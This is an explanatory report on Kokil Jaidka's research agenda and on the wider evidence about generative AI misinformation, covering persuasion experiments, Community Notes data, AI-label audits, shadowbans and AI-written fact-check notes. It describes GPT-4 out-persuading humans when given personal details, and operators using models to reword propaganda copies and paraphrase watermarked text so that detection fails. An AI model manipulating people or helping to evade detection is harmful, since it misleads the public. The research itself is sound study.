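# Kokil Jaidka on generative AI, misinformation and social media platforms

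## How Jaidka and her co-authors say generative AI changes misinformation

Kokil Jaidka works at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where she is an associate professor of computational communication. She builds computer models of language to study how people communicate online, especially how social media shapes political behaviour and wellbeing. She was previously a computer scientist at Adobe Research and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. Jaidka lists herself as project principal investigator on a Singapore Ministry of Education grant for "Digital Information Resilience", which runs from 2023 to 2028. Resilience here means people's ability to judge and share information well despite false content. NUS (2024) names Chen Tsuhan, a professor in its School of Computing, as leader of the programme, a team of 40 researchers called Information Gyroscope, or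 iGyro.

*Misinformation, Disinformation, and Generative AI* is the programme's main policy paper on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Jaidka, Chen and their colleagues, thirteen authors from computing, law, public policy and communications, published it online in August 2024 and in print in February 2025. It is a research agenda, in which they say what they think is happening, describe tools they have built elsewhere and list the studies they intend to run, but report no new experiment. Their diagnosis therefore has to be judged on other people's evidence, much of which is newer than the paper.

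### The terms

Jaidka and her co-authors sort false and harmful information into three types by intent. Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads deliberately to further an agenda. Mal-information is information that someone spreads to do harm. They include both "harmful truths or falsehoods" in this last type, although the term normally covers only true information, such as a private person's home address posted so that strangers will harass her. The university's announcement of the programme, *Building Digital Information Resilience in a Post-Truth World* (2023), gives the normal definition.

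The wider definition of mal-information makes it overlap with disinformation. A forged bank statement that someone circulates to ruin a candidate, for example, now counts as both. But generative AI mostly produces fabrications, and little of that output could count as mal-information under the narrower definition.

Disinformation can also become misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on, as the uncle does when he forwards the forged bank statement. Researchers who count posts can seldom see intent, so they mostly call all false content online misinformation, which is also the everyday sense of the word.

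### Three reasons for concern, and a point about tailoring

Jaidka and her co-authors give three reasons why generative AI needs study in its own right. First, fakes have become so convincing that it is hard to work out where content came from. Second, production has become cheap and open to everyone. Free software can now make videos of politicians saying things they never said, and language models, which generate text, can write a fluent argument for any position. Third, people lose trust even in reputable sources.

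Jaidka and her co-authors give a muddled account of the fall in trust. They attribute it to an "illusory truth effect" associated with generative AI. In psychology, that term means that a claim feels truer the more often people have met it, which would explain why people believe more falsehoods but not why they believe fewer truths. The study they cite here, by Saifuddin Ahmed in 2023, is about third-person perception, people's belief that deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of real people) sway others more than themselves. Jaidka and her co-authors probably mean that people who have heard that any video might be fake have a reason to doubt the real ones. A politician caught on camera can exploit that doubt by calling the recording a fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

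They add that a generative model can fit a false claim to a platform's format and to the individual reader. They cite *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that tailored chatbots can persuade better than people do. The researchers paid Americans to debate a set question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In this early version of the study, with 820 people, participants who faced GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who faced a human.

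The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 participants and reports nearly the same figure, 81.2%, with a wide confidence interval from 26% to 161%. This is an increase in odds, which sounds bigger than it is. Odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 1.812/2.812, so the informed GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Its average advantage was about a third of a point on the five-point scale.

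It is unclear whether the tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 without personal details also did somewhat better than humans, by a margin that could be chance. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them (P = 0.04), but they withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. After fixing a calculation error, they put the value at 0.07, and they now accept that this comparison alone cannot establish that personal details help. Larger experiments suggest that they help a little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study with 91,000 persuasive conversations, giving the model information about the other person increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. So chatbots can match human persuaders,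 but the argument about tailoring is weak. Salvi and colleagues also tested opinions on matters such as school uniforms, not belief in false claims.

### A fake post from maker to reader

Jaidka and her co-authors divide the life of a piece of content into creation, dissemination and consumption. They divide iGyro's research into three "spheres": consumer behaviour, the digital information pipeline, and regulation.

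Suppose a man wants a town to distrust its water supply. He asks an image generator for a photograph of dead fish in the local reservoir, and a language model for a caption, then for thirty more in different voices and four languages. This is creation, which the pipeline sphere covers. One group of researchers in that sphere looks for inconsistencies that reveal a fake, such as a picture that does not match its text.

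The man posts his material from a handful of accounts. Recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, show it to people who lingered over similar posts, and some of them share it. A different group of researchers within the pipeline sphere studies how material spreads this way. One of their methods, taken from epidemiology, estimates how likely each user is to take up a news item from their network, much as an epidemiologist estimates who will catch a virus.

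A resident might then find the photograph in her family's group chat. This is consumption, and the pipeline sphere also has a group for it, which builds tools to help readers like her compare a claim with what other sources say. The consumer behaviour sphere covers her own decisions, such as whether she looks for an independent source or one that confirms what she already suspected, and whether she would forward the picture while doubting it. The team plans controlled experiments in which people rate how likely a claim is to be true and then choose whether to share it.

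Regulation can apply to the post, the man who made it, Mei if she forwards it, the platform, or conceivably the image generator. The plan for the regulation sphere is to survey such laws around the world and compare how they work in Singapore and four other Asian cities.

Textbook models of belief assume that each piece of evidence is independent of the others, but Jaidka and her co-authors point out that online information is often repeated, altered or false. Treating such related reports as independent is a mistake called *correlation neglect*. They cite laboratory work on it by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, and want to find out how much people correct for the overlap.

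Say that Mei starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the water is contaminated, which is odds of 1 to 9. Say also that a report of contamination is three times as likely to reach her if the water is bad as if it is fine. Bayes' rule then tells her to multiply her odds by 3 for every independent report, so that after *n* of them

odds = (1/9) × 3ⁿ.

One report raises her odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If three posts all go back to the same man, she should stay at 25%, because the other two add nothing. If she treats them as three separate witnesses, her odds rise to 27 to 9, or 75%. Five posts counted this way would bring her to 96%.

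Generative AI can make misinformation more effective without making any single lie more persuasive, because it can easily produce many copies that don't look like copies. Spammers used to paste the same text everywhere, which made them easy to spot. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) describe operators who have a model reword every copy, a practice known as "AIPasta". They cite an experiment by Dash and colleagues in which people were more likely to mistake the reworded posts for a real consensus than the identical ones. This explains what AI adds more exactly than the reasons Jaidka and her co-authors list, and it follows from their remarks on independence.

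### How much there is and how far it travels

The best counts come from X because its Community Notes system, in which users write and rate short corrections to posts, leaves a public record. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a note that raters had found helpful. They used a language model to identify notes that referred to AI-generated content, and tested its labels against human coders. They found such notes on 6,024 posts, or 7.33%.

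Those posts were about twice as likely as other misleading posts to be entertainment, and they came from accounts with fewer followers, 596,000 on average compared with 882,000. They also drew 15.9% more reposts and 12.3% more impressions when topic, type of media, follower count and several other features were held constant.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, extended the count to January 2026, using some 150,000 pairs of notes and posts about images and videos. AI-generated content made up 16.3% of the image set and 12.8% of the video set. Comparing the two studies can't establish a trend, because Drolsbach and colleagues included posts without pictures and kept only helpful notes. Within the newer data, however, the monthly numbers rise, and they jump after the release of generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. That is what one would expect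 if limited access to tools had been holding producers back, and it supports the claim that easier production matters. But real images and videos with a false story attached, which can be produced without AI, were much more common, at 60.2% of the image set and 75.6% of the video set.

These changes all concern the supply of misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that supply was never the constraint, because false content was already plentiful and free. The average internet user consumes very little of it, and a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with low trust in institutions, consumes most of it. Attention is finite, so extra fakes will have little effect on what people see. They argue that better fakes would not change much either, since Photoshop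 has been around for decades and reliable content far outnumbers misleading content. To tip the balance toward misinformation, AI would have to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news.

Simon and colleagues deny that people will see or believe many more falsehoods just because production has become cheaper. AI text on the web has since become an example of supply growing faster than attention. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), hardly any webpages had AI-generated text on them before 2022, but by August 2026 almost a quarter did, in a sample of more than five million pages. The growth came largely from the pages least central in the web's network of links, and the most central pages were the least likely to contain such text. The study counts all AI text, true or false, so it is evidence only about cost and attention.

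The figures from X slightly weaken Simon and colleagues' argument, because AI-generated fakes draw more engagement than the false posts they compete with. But the figures do not refute it, because AI fakes may merely displace other fakes without raising total exposure, which neither study of X measured. The essay is also limited because its evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, as Simon and colleagues concede, and because it predates the current video generators.

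Drolsbach and colleagues put 76.8% of the AI-generated posts in the lowest class of believability, compared with 61.5% of the others. However, a language model made these ratings, and the researchers had told it that users had flagged every post as misleading, so the ratings may not show whether people believe the fakes. Fakes that nobody notices are also missing from the data because they get no note. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) give one example of a convincing fake in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. In March 2026, an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv fooled even Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, who shared it.

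In a broader study, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 fact-checks of content that might involve AI, published by the British charity Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. The other 46 could cause such harm, from financial scams to street violence. This supports Simon and colleagues' view of the typical fake but allows for serious exceptions.

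Around the 2024 elections, Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India. In both places they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India they also spoke to consultants and influencers who make political content. Fact-checkers and other "defenders" in both places had mainly expected deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made the use of AI obvious, for example by giving a candidate a cartoonish look, to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. They valued AI for its efficiency, since it let them work in languages they did not speak, turn text into video, and vary their posts to escape detection. The interviews support the claim that content has become cheap to produce and weaken the assumption that its main purpose is deception. However, creators who talk to researchers have good reason to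 play down deceit, and the interviewees did not include anonymous troll groups, which have little reputation to lose.

The evidence favours Jaidka and her co-authors on the difficulty of tracing sources. Taiwanese fact-checkers used to recognise influence operations by errors in converting simplified to traditional Chinese characters, and Daepp and colleagues report that AI helps operators avoid these errors. Specialists are often unsure even whether AI was involved. Full Fact said without reservation that it was in 33 of the 112 British cases, and wrote "almost certainly" or something close to it in 13 more. The counts from X are probably too low because they depend on volunteers recognising AI and, usually, saying so in a note.

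The claim that AI-generated content lowers trust in reputable news has the least evidence, and none of these studies measured that effect. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues class 94 of their 112 items as giving the public more reason for distrust, but they judged the content and did not measure anyone's trust. Simon and colleagues grant that there is limited evidence for the liar's dividend, but think its success depends more on partisanship and prior trust in the speaker than on the technology. They also warn that alarm about AI can itself reduce trust in accurate news. If they are right, some of the damage that Jaidka and her co-authors attribute to generative AI may come from warnings about it.

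## Detection, labels and limits on sharing

Instead of writing a correction, a platform can label posts that contain misinformation, slow their spread or hide them. To label a post as AI-generated, the platform must detect the use of AI unless the poster discloses it.

### Detecting fakes and mismatches

Jaidka and her co-authors want to detect false headlines on genuine pictures, true headlines on irrelevant pictures, and posts where both are fabricated. Their software checks for inconsistencies at three levels.

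The lowest level is the *signal*, meaning the recorded data. If the man in the reservoir example pastes dead fish from one photograph into another, the fish may show traces of different file compression, and software may find the edge of the cut. At the level of *objects*, the things in the picture are inconsistent with each other, as when the fish are lit from the left and the jetty from the right. At the level of *meaning*, the post mixes two events. The man might caption a genuine photograph of fish that died in a heatwave abroad as the local reservoir. The file is unaltered, so software has to compare the picture with the caption and with outside knowledge. Some of the co-authors built a tool for this called Sniffer, a language model that also reads images and explains why a picture and its text do not belong together.

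Checks for splices are much less useful on images generated entirely by a model, because those images have no pasted edges to find. Checks on meaning remain useful, and they also address the most common problem in the counts from X, which is real images shared with false stories. AI labels don't help with that problem because no AI was involved.

Jaidka and her co-authors describe generation and detection as developing in competition, with generation ahead. They don't measure the gap, but Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect one in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a review of research from 2019 to 2024. An attacker can easily produce new variants until one gets past the detector, while the platform has to check everything quickly and loses users' trust when it flags genuine posts. Even a very accurate detector can flag more genuine posts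 than fakes. If 1 post in 100 is fake and the detector correctly classifies 98% of both fake and genuine posts, then out of 10,000 posts it will catch 98 of the 100 fakes but also flag 198 genuine posts, so about two out of three flags will be wrong.

### Which posts get a label

Platforms therefore rely mostly on marks that the generator leaves in a file. These can be metadata (text fields stored with the image), a signed record of the file's origin under the C2PA industry standard, or a watermark (a signal built into the content).

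Jaidka and her co-authors seem undecided about labelling. In their discussion of policy, they call labelling synthetic content a "challenging game of catch-up". They consider synthetic text nearly impossible to label consistently, and expect images and video to become so too. Yet in their conclusion they write that labelling human-made content and watermarking images are becoming more feasible, although few users check such information.

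Most of the conflict disappears once labelling by platforms is distinguished from marking by the source. A platform that labels all synthetic content has to catch people who are trying to hide it, whereas a news agency that signs its own photographs, or a company that watermarks everything its generator produces, does not. However, the absence of a mark doesn't prove whether content is real or synthetic. AI text remains hard to identify even when companies are willing to mark it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out before the 2024 US election that anyone can have a second model rephrase watermarked text, and that a classifier OpenAI built to recognise AI text without a watermark missed about three-quarters of it.

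For images and video, the best recent evidence comes from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, the researchers used ten popular generators to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram did best, with 14 of 17, and X worst, with 7 of 17. The researchers had not tried to hide that the files were AI-generated, and 15 of the 17 contained marks that free tools could read, but the platforms often failed to act on them. For example, neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled the files from OpenAI's tools.

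The platforms also stripped most of the marks from the files they published, so a labelled video that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may well appear there without a label. But the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read survived. This is some evidence against the prediction that AI-generated images will become as hard to detect as AI-generated text, at least when nobody tries to remove the watermark.

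Labels were scarcer on posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found by searching the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They examined 400 of these posts and judged 43 to be deepfakes, in the broad sense of realistic synthetic content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few posts, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The experts probably missed some fakes too, since five posts in which they had found no clear sign of AI had AI labels.

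Still, the platforms' labelling is improving. In earlier upload tests by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, YouTube labelled about half of the files, TikTok a third and Instagram only 14%. Those tests used different files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Users can also overlook existing labels. Instagram puts some labels only in the post's description, one or two taps away, and just 60% of the Instagram labels in the audit were directly visible.

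### What labels do to readers

A label that people do see makes them more sceptical of a fake image, but its wording matters. For *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post, unlabelled or with one of several labels, containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. The label barely changed whether people said they would share the post (a drop of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance).

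Labelling the image "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and made people less willing to share it. In the second experiment, an "AI-generated" label with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Platforms mostly use plain "AI-generated" labels, which tell people how an image was made but do little to stop it spreading. The effects may be smaller in a real feed, where people scroll past quickly. Even in the experiment, some participants said they had not noticed the label at first.

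AI labels do not seem to make arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports that the messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and that it made no difference whether a label named AI or a human expert as the author, although most participants believed the labels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a large British survey experiment in which readers judged labelled text less accurate, but their support for the policy it described did not change significantly. This is plausible because the quality of an argument does not depend on who wrote it, whereas a photograph persuades because people take it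 for a record of something that happened, which an AI label undermines.

Labels may also change how people see unlabelled posts. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether each event had taken place. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, a plain AI label lowered belief in the labelled image by 0.091, and seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.019.

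The side effect is only a fifth as large, but it applies to far more posts. Labels reduce total belief in misleading images only if they reach at least

0.019 / (0.019 + 0.091) ≈ 17%

of them. In the count by Chrysidis and colleagues, only 16.3% of the misleading images on X were AI-generated, so even a perfect system of AI labels would fall just short. This is a rough calculation. It assumes that the side effect is just as large for real photographs with false captions, which Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test, and that it does not shrink when labels are rare. It also leaves out a benefit: the increase was clearest for genuine photographs of real events, which people ought to believe.

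However, another user study supports the worry about false captions. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants who saw labels used them to judge whether a post was true. They got better at rejecting false claims with labelled AI images, but more often believed misleading posts with unlabelled images, including human-made images.

### Teaching people about generative AI

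If labels reach too few posts, one alternative is to warn people about generative AI in general. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested this in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a similar video about making art, with a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, and said whether they thought each event had occurred.

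People who had watched the disinformation video called more of the news fake than the control group did. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times as high, which is roughly four percentage points. But they were no better at telling which items were fake. Tulin and colleagues measured this with an index from signal detection theory,

*d′* = *z*(share of one kind of item judged correctly) − *z*(share of the other kind misjudged as the first),

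where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0, and so does someone who calls everything fake. The control group averaged 0.12 and the disinformation group 0.14, a difference well within chance. The average for all participants, 0.15, corresponds to about 53% correct answers from a person with no leaning either way.

The extra suspicion is less certain than the lack of improvement. A separate test found no significant difference in the groups' overall leaning towards "fake", and the art group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The videos contained no advice on how to spot a fake, so the experiment provides little evidence about courses that teach people to check sources. It does suggest that warnings alone can make genuine news seem somewhat less credible, which is the harm Simon and colleagues feared.

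Many people already doubt genuine images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Those who believed the image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower, even when the photograph was authentic. Some of that gap may arise because people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to suspect its pictures.

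### Slowing down sharing

Other measures leave the content alone and add friction to sharing. When a user is about to repost an article they haven't opened, a "read before you share" prompt suggests reading it first, but the user can still share it unread. Jaidka and her co-authors say that such prompts have made people share news more consciously but may not have reversed the trend towards toxicity on platforms. They cite no study for this, and toxicity is a separate problem from falsehood. A prompt can help when an article does not support its headline, but it would not help with the reservoir picture, which has no article for Mei to read before she forwards it.

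Forwarding limits can be applied to any message. WhatsApp introduced them in India in 2018, after mobs killed several people over rumours spread on the app. Jaidka and her co-authors compare the limits to stock exchange circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices spiral. They cite a study by Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues that used data from India, Brazil and Indonesia and found that limits can delay the spread of content but do not stop disinformation campaigns in public groups.

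A lower forwarding limit slows a rumour's spread, but the growth is still exponential. Suppose that everyone who receives a rumour forwards it to as many people as the app allows. With a limit of 20, it reaches 20⁴ = 160,000 people in the fourth round. With a limit of 5, it reaches only 625 in that round but passes 160,000 in the eighth. The delay helps if fact-checkers use it or if people lose interest in the meantime. An organised campaign is harder to slow down, because its members can post directly in many groups and use generative AI to reword the message each time instead of forwarding it.

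### Shadowbans on Twitter

A platform can also hide a user's posts without telling them, a practice called shadowbanning. Jaidka studied it on Twitter, before the platform became X, with Subhayan Mukerjee of NUS and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania. Twitter had said in 2018 that any apparent shadowbans were just a result of how it ranked content, while some American conservatives accused it of secretly silencing them.

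The researchers used location-tagged tweets to sample 30 users from each of 1,607 US counties. They checked the usernames on Shadowban.eu five times in June and July 2020 and once in June 2021. The site tested whether an account was missing from search suggestions, whether its tweets were missing from search results, and whether its replies were invisible to others or appeared only after a click on "show more replies".

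The preprint *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021) found that 6.2% of 41,092 accounts had at least one shadowban restriction at some point. The published article, *Silenced on social media* (2023), uses a smaller sample of about 25,000 accounts and also calls shadowbans rare. The six snapshots would have missed any ban that began and ended between them, so the share over the whole year was probably higher.

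Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned, and verified accounts were less likely. Twitter more often pushed down replies from accounts that posted offensive or political tweets, whether left-wing or right-wing. After allowing for incivility, bot-like behaviour and network size, the researchers found little sign that Twitter targeted right-wing accounts. The effects of content were unstable. For example, hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021.

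The audit shows whom Twitter hid, but not whether hiding them reduced misinformation. The team has since taken up that question in *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, a poster on work in progress, with a new round of testing under way in April 2025. According to the poster, verified accounts posted 12% of the misleading tweets in Community Notes data, and misinformation spreads more easily because these accounts are less likely to be shadowbanned. This link is weak because the poster's 12% means little unless we know what share of all tweets came from verified accounts, and because the verified badge, which Twitter once gave to notable people, was later available for anyone to buy.

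The results therefore no longer describe the platform, but the case for outside audits still holds. Neither Twitter's denial nor its critics' anecdotes could settle whether it hid accounts or favoured one side. Repeated tests on a broad sample answered both questions better, and only repetition revealed how quickly the rules changed. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes also asked Twitter to publish the technical features of its algorithms. Researchers still have to work around the platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to scrape posts for their 2026 audit of AI labels because the platforms' official data access for researchers does not include the labels.

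## Fact-checks and crowd-sourced notes, written by people or by AI

Readers can learn from an AI label how a picture was made, but not whether the story attached to it is true. For that, they need a correction. Meta used to pay independent fact-checking organisations to research and write corrections for Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025, it announced that it would end these partnerships in the United States and let users write the corrections, in a system modelled on X's Community Notes.

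It is hard to tell how well the replacement works. EFCSN (2025), a network of European fact-checking organisations, complained that Meta had asked its Oversight Board for advice on the notes without disclosing any usage numbers. Fact-checkers have a stake in this, but outsiders can't test Meta's system. According to another submission to the Board, *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), neither Meta nor TikTok has published the algorithm behind its notes. Almost all the evidence comes from X because it publishes its code and data.

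### How a note gets onto a post

Suppose the man in the reservoir example uses X to post his genuine photograph of fish that died abroad. A user who doubts it can request a note, which flags the post for volunteers called contributors. One of them writes a short note with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software combines the ratings into a score, and if the score is high enough, X displays the note under the post for everyone. Human contributors can also write a note without a request.

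If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could choose which notes appear. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. It codes the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

μ is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes in general. The user's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, so their product is positive when the note suits the user's side and negative when it suits the other side. *i*ₙ is the note's appeal to people on any side. The software looks for the values that best reproduce people's ratings. It infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, and on X these largely match left and right. Only *i*ₙ counts as the note's score, and it has to exceed 0.4, as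 Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) explain in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*.

Say that the town is divided over its mayor. Supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and opponents −1, the baseline is 0.3, and no rater is unusually generous. One contributor writes that the mayor's enemies are lying about the water again. All 90 supporters who rate this note find it helpful and all 10 opponents find it unhelpful, so

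0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.

Adding the two equations gives *i*ₙ = 0.2, so X does not display the note, although 90% of its raters found it helpful. Another contributor writes only that the photograph shows a lake abroad, and links to the original. In each camp, 80% of raters find this note helpful. The average rating is 0.8 on both sides, so *f*ₙ is 0 and *i*ₙ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. X displays this note even though a smaller share of its raters found it helpful.

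The real calculation also pulls every score towards zero, which holds back notes with few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), members of X's Community Notes team, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

### What human notes achieve

Notes reduce the spread of posts once X displays them. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 that had a proposed note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that views, likes and reposts had grown in the same way until X displayed the note. After that, the posts with notes drew 46.1% fewer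 reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison.

Over a post's whole life, however, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views, because most of the spread had happened before the notes appeared. Notes that appeared within 12 hours were associated with 24.9% fewer reposts in total, and those that took more than 47 hours with 0.1% fewer. Notes about altered media were among those with the largest effects, which is encouraging for corrections of AI fakes. But the fastest and slowest notes may also differ in other ways, and so may notes on different subjects.

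Most notes take longer. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 30,791 notes on health claims. The first note took a median of 10.4 hours to be written, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict on it. Slaughter and colleagues estimate a 12.3% reduction in total reposts for the group that includes notes appearing after 17.6 hours.

The system's main weakness is that it leaves posts uncorrected, because most notes never appear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that raters had judged 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 helpful, while 87.1% still had no verdict. Some of these have too few ratings, and others have plenty but only from one side. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. The notes that do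 appear seem to be mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes on that subject to be correct.

Note writers use professional fact-checks, although Meta's change of policy treats notes as a substitute for them. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, classified the links in 664,000 English notes. At least 5% of the notes linked to a fact-checking source, about four times the share in an earlier study. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. Notes on posts belonging to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources.

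Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking. This is too strong for notes in general, since 93% of the helpful ones didn't link to a fact-check, though some of their writers may have read one without citing it. The conclusion is more convincing for notes on conspiracy theories, which take more time to refute than a volunteer is likely to give. Correcting a misused photograph, by contrast, often takes only a link to the original.

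### AI-written notes in the laboratory

If notes are too few and too late, AI might write more of them sooner. Jaidka and her co-authors suggest in their policy paper that language models could help with corrections. Her group's tests of the idea, a year apart, gave different results.

The earlier test, ModBench, appeared in a 2025 workshop paper by Singh, Wu and colleagues, *On the Limitations of LLM-Synthesized Social Media Misinformation Moderation*. Jaidka is the last of its four authors, and the first, Sahajpreet Singh, is her doctoral student. The researchers asked a range of open and commercial models to write notes for misleading tweets that already had human-written ones. The models saw examples of human notes and the web sources the human writers had used, so they didn't have to find evidence themselves. The researchers still found "persistent and significant flaws" when they checked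 the models' notes for accuracy, coherence and reliable citations. They concluded that accurate moderation still needed trustworthy information written by people.

The later test starts from a different diagnosis, that models search badly because they don't first work out what a reader needs to know. Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, built a system that writes a note in three phases:

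1. A model lists what is missing from the post, and from any unfinished human notes on it. There are six kinds of gap, such as a claim without support, a vague reference or missing context. The model rates how serious each gap is and suggests a search query for it.
2. A model with web access searches for evidence on the most serious gaps and writes it up as a short article.
3. A model without web access condenses the article into a note. Its instructions are to leave out anything the article does not support, and to cite only links that appear there.

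One tweet in the study claimed that Democrats had voted for the government to publish child sexual abuse material. Five contributors had written conflicting notes. The system identified the name of the law as missing information, and the search found that it was the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which expressly prohibits releasing such material. A general search about the legality of abuse material could have produced a true note that did not address the tweet's claim.

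The researchers tested GitSearch on 488 political tweets from May to September 2025. It produced notes for 99% of them, while a rival method that summarises existing human notes could handle only the 54% that had any. Two evaluators then compared notes on 100 of the tweets. In 69% of comparisons, they preferred GitSearch's notes to the human notes that X had displayed. They rated GitSearch's notes 3.87 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, against 3.36 for the human notes. The advantage came mainly from including the necessary context, which GitSearch's notes did 87% of the time and human notes 69%. The difference in factual accuracy (99% against 94%) was not significant.

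The same model with an ordinary web search scored 3.44, and GitSearch beat it in 59% of comparisons. If each tweet gave one comparison, 59 out of 100 could be due to chance. But GitSearch also did better in an automated evaluation of the full set, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

These results overstate how well the system would work on a live platform. The system searched the web long after the human contributors had written their notes, when more evidence was available. The evaluators were two researchers, not a politically divided crowd. The dataset leaves out tweets whose notes depended on an image or video, so the test doesn't cover the fakes that Jaidka and her co-authors worry about most. Singh and colleagues recommend using the system only with human oversight.

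### AI-written notes on X

X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, which allowed Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run the field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The AI notes are marked as AI-written, and human contributors rate them like any others. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's system posted 1,614 notes on 1,597 tweets, using one model to search the web and X and another, GPT-5-mini, to write the notes. They compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of tweets, using 108,169 ratings.

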